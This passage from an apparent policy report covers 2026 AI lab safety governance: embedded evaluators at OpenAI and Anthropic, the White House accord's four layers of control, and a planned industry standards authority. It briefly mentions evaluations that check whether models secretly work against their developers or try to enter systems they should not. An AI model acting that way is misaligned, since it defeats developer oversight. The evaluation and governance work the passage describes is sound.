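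Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is narrower, but it will still check whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it inside the company, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

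NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of OpenAI's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling its weaker White House commitments and had not mentioned the pledge.

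Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word, though on a small scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's power is to publish, and neither developer has announced that its evaluators may stop a release.

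Competition therefore gave Anthropic a reason to drop a demanding promise in February 2026 and gave OpenAI a reason to match a less demanding one that September. But "employee-level access" had no agreed definition, so OpenAI could offer much less than Anthropic under a similar name.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's pledge, six companies signed a joint text with Trump at the White House. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, though most people call it the White House accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of control:

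1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by a model to enter computer systems it should not.
2. An internal team with real authority checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
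4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

This resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Each layer of review exists because the one before it may miss or hide a problem. An engineer may miss a warning, the internal team may not want to delay a product, and the outside auditor may depend on the executives who hired it. A board committee that speaks directly with the auditor can learn of problems that executives would rather hide.

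The accord is short and vague about how much of this a company must do. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* put the accord at 308 words and noted that it uses "should" throughout, sets no deadlines and provides no penalties. *Incumbent Advantage* also argued that the signatories gave up nothing because they already operated all four layers.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance. If every company already had all four layers, none would need these deadlines, so AI Central's claim was probably too sweeping.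 An auditor hired at the end of December will have a month to work before the board committee meets, and the committee may be reviewing standards the company has only just adopted.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the dates still carry no penalties. A broken promise could have legal consequences anyway, because American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do. But a regulator would have to show that the company had misled people, which is difficult when the text is full of "should".

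The accord's largest gap is that it doesn't say what qualifies an auditor or how much the company must show the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. A company could meet the December deadline by using either METR or a consultant that reads its policies and never tests a model. Responsible Care's outside auditors, who certified management practices, made no measurable difference.

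American companies have made promises to a White House before. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that Apple became the sixteenth company to accept the commitments of 2023 and calls them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Six months later Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI, which had built on the commitments. The companies had not withdrawn, but the administration that had asked for the promises was no longer in office to follow up on them. The new accord also depends on one administration's interest, unless Congress or a regulator turns it into law, a possibility its text mentions.

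### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the six signatories, want a permanent body that would do more. They have held working-group meetings since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful systems before release.

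Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information. Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord a few days later, which suggests they considered it much less burdensome than a regulator.

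The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies must carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The last two functions would fill the gaps that have weakened the other schemes. An agreed definition of employee-level access, for example, would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI's programme met Altman's pledge. Certification would establish who counts as an auditor under the White House accord.

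The founders have not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American testing institute, already does some testing, but some members of the working group think the center lacks the resources to test frontier models. If two bodies ran similar tests, they could give a developer different results, but the second might catch problems the first missed.

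The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar people from the industry. It has this power because the law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

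The Standards Authority would start with no law requiring developers to join and no agency supervising it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. If it threatened to expel a member for releasing a dangerous model, the member could leave and release the model anyway. It would then resemble the Frontier Model Forum with a larger staff more than FINRA, at least until a government, insurer or major customer began to require its certificate.

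In late September the companies hoped to launch their AI safety group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They do not seem to have done so by early December. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached everyone on its list. One candidate for scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who founded METR. She would bring rare expertise, but she would also advise a body that decides whether METR and its competitors qualify as auditors.

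The founders have not decided who could join. They do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. The authority would write its own tests to determine which models are capable enough to need evaluation, so its standards could cover these developers later.

### Would it keep out smaller and open developers?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for guardrails but questioned who was drafting them, who had been left out and which companies they would benefit. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, so it evidently does not object to common promises in general. Federal Trade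 Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also described the large labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, according to AI Central.

The worry has a sound economic basis. If an evaluation costs $5 million per model, that is 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Founding developers can also write their own practices into the rules. A requirement for a board committee and a separate internal audit team suits a company that already has both, but a research group of forty people might have to hire for months before it could release anything.

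Exempting small developers from the main duties, as California's SB 53 does, addresses much of this. But the Standards Authority plans to select models by capability, which makes more sense for safety because a model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. A small developer with an unusually capable model would then need help rather than an exemption. The founders could charge fees in proportion to revenue and publish their testing tools for anyone to use.

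Open models raise a harder problem. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, fix a safeguard quickly and cut off a customer. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. A standard that required monitoring after release would therefore exclude open models. The large labs would profit from that because they sell access to closed models, but the risk from open models is still real.

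The fairest solution would probably be to set an acceptable level of risk and let developers choose how to meet it. An open developer could show that its model lacks a dangerous capability even with its safeguards removed. Less capable models could pass this test easily. The test might still rule out open release of the most capable models, but open developers would accept that more readily from a body in which they had a vote.

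### Can rivals legally agree on safety?

Competitors that agree on common rules also risk breaking competition law. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefit.

A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement among competitors legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an American engineering society's rule against competing on price, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Ten years later the court ruled against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a meeting of the fire protection association with people recruited to vote against plastic pipes, which they said were unsafe in a fire. This second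 case is close to what Gomez fears, because established companies used a real standards body and a plausible safety argument to shut out a rival product.

European law is similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission accepted that carmakers may cooperate on technology, but it objected to these companies agreeing to hold back an improvement, even though they had not fixed prices.

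The antitrust risk to AI developers depends on what they agree to do. Adopting a common test for biological risks or sharing a warning about a flaw in a safeguard does not deprive customers of anything, and courts would probably see a clear benefit. Certifying auditors is also fairly safe if the criteria are public and the founders' competitors can qualify. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because rivals would be deciding together to give customers less than competition would. Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on the pace of development carries this greater risk. His evaluator pledge did not need an agreement.

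Companies can reduce the risk in several ways. A 2004 law protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them, from the triple damages that normally apply in competition cases. To qualify, a body must notify the authorities, be open to interested parties and balance their interests. Letting Cohere and the open developers in would therefore help answer both objections. Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, although its answer does not bind private plaintiffs.

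Government supervision gives stronger protection from competition law. Courts have excused some conduct by securities firms and exchanges because a federal agency supervises it closely. The Standards Authority would lack that protection because the White House left it to the companies. An agreed slowdown would almost certainly need the government's approval or a new law. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to the joint pause that Anthropic says would be safer than pausing alone, but it is a weak reason to avoid common tests and incident reports.

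### One standard or several?

The same few American companies appear in almost every scheme.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Members | Signed | Founders |
| Meta | Signed | Member | Signed | Not expected in the first round |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Members | No | No announced role |
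| Nvidia | Signed later | No | Signed | No announced role |
| xAI | Signed | No | Signed | No announced role |
| Cohere | Signed | No | No | Its chief executive objects |
| Mistral AI | Signed | No | No | No announced role |
| Zhipu | Signed | No | No | No announced role |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No announced role |

The later schemes have fewer members than the Seoul commitments, and their terms are more specific. The Seoul commitments attracted companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East by letting each write its own rules. All six signatories of the White House accord are American. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that these resembled the Seoul commitments in many respects,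 such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. The Chinese commitments are more a parallel to Seoul's than a rival, because a developer could follow both.

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented a new scheme, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. A company can endorse the principles without changing anything it does. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that under the principles, developers and the businesses that use their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but that the text is not meant to shape future regulation.

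The schemes are converging on a common set of practices. Nearly all involve testing for the same few dangers and some outside check, and one piece of work can satisfy several schemes. For example, Anthropic's arrangement with METR fulfils Amodei's pledge and counts towards the White House accord. The EU's Code of Practice, which most of these companies have signed, calls for much of the same material and is backed by a law.

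The developers have not converged on how strict those practices should be, and the number of schemes makes it easier for them to avoid doing so. A company with several codes to choose from can usually find one it has followed. OpenAI, for example, could measure its evaluator programme against the accord instead of its chief executive's stronger promise.

The Standards Authority could turn the list into a single standard if the White House, the EU and large customers adopted its definitions. Meta, Nvidia and xAI would then have to satisfy auditors certified by a body that three of their competitors founded. Zuckerberg and Huang have already helped stop one regulator, so their companies would probably demand seats on the Authority's board before accepting its rules.
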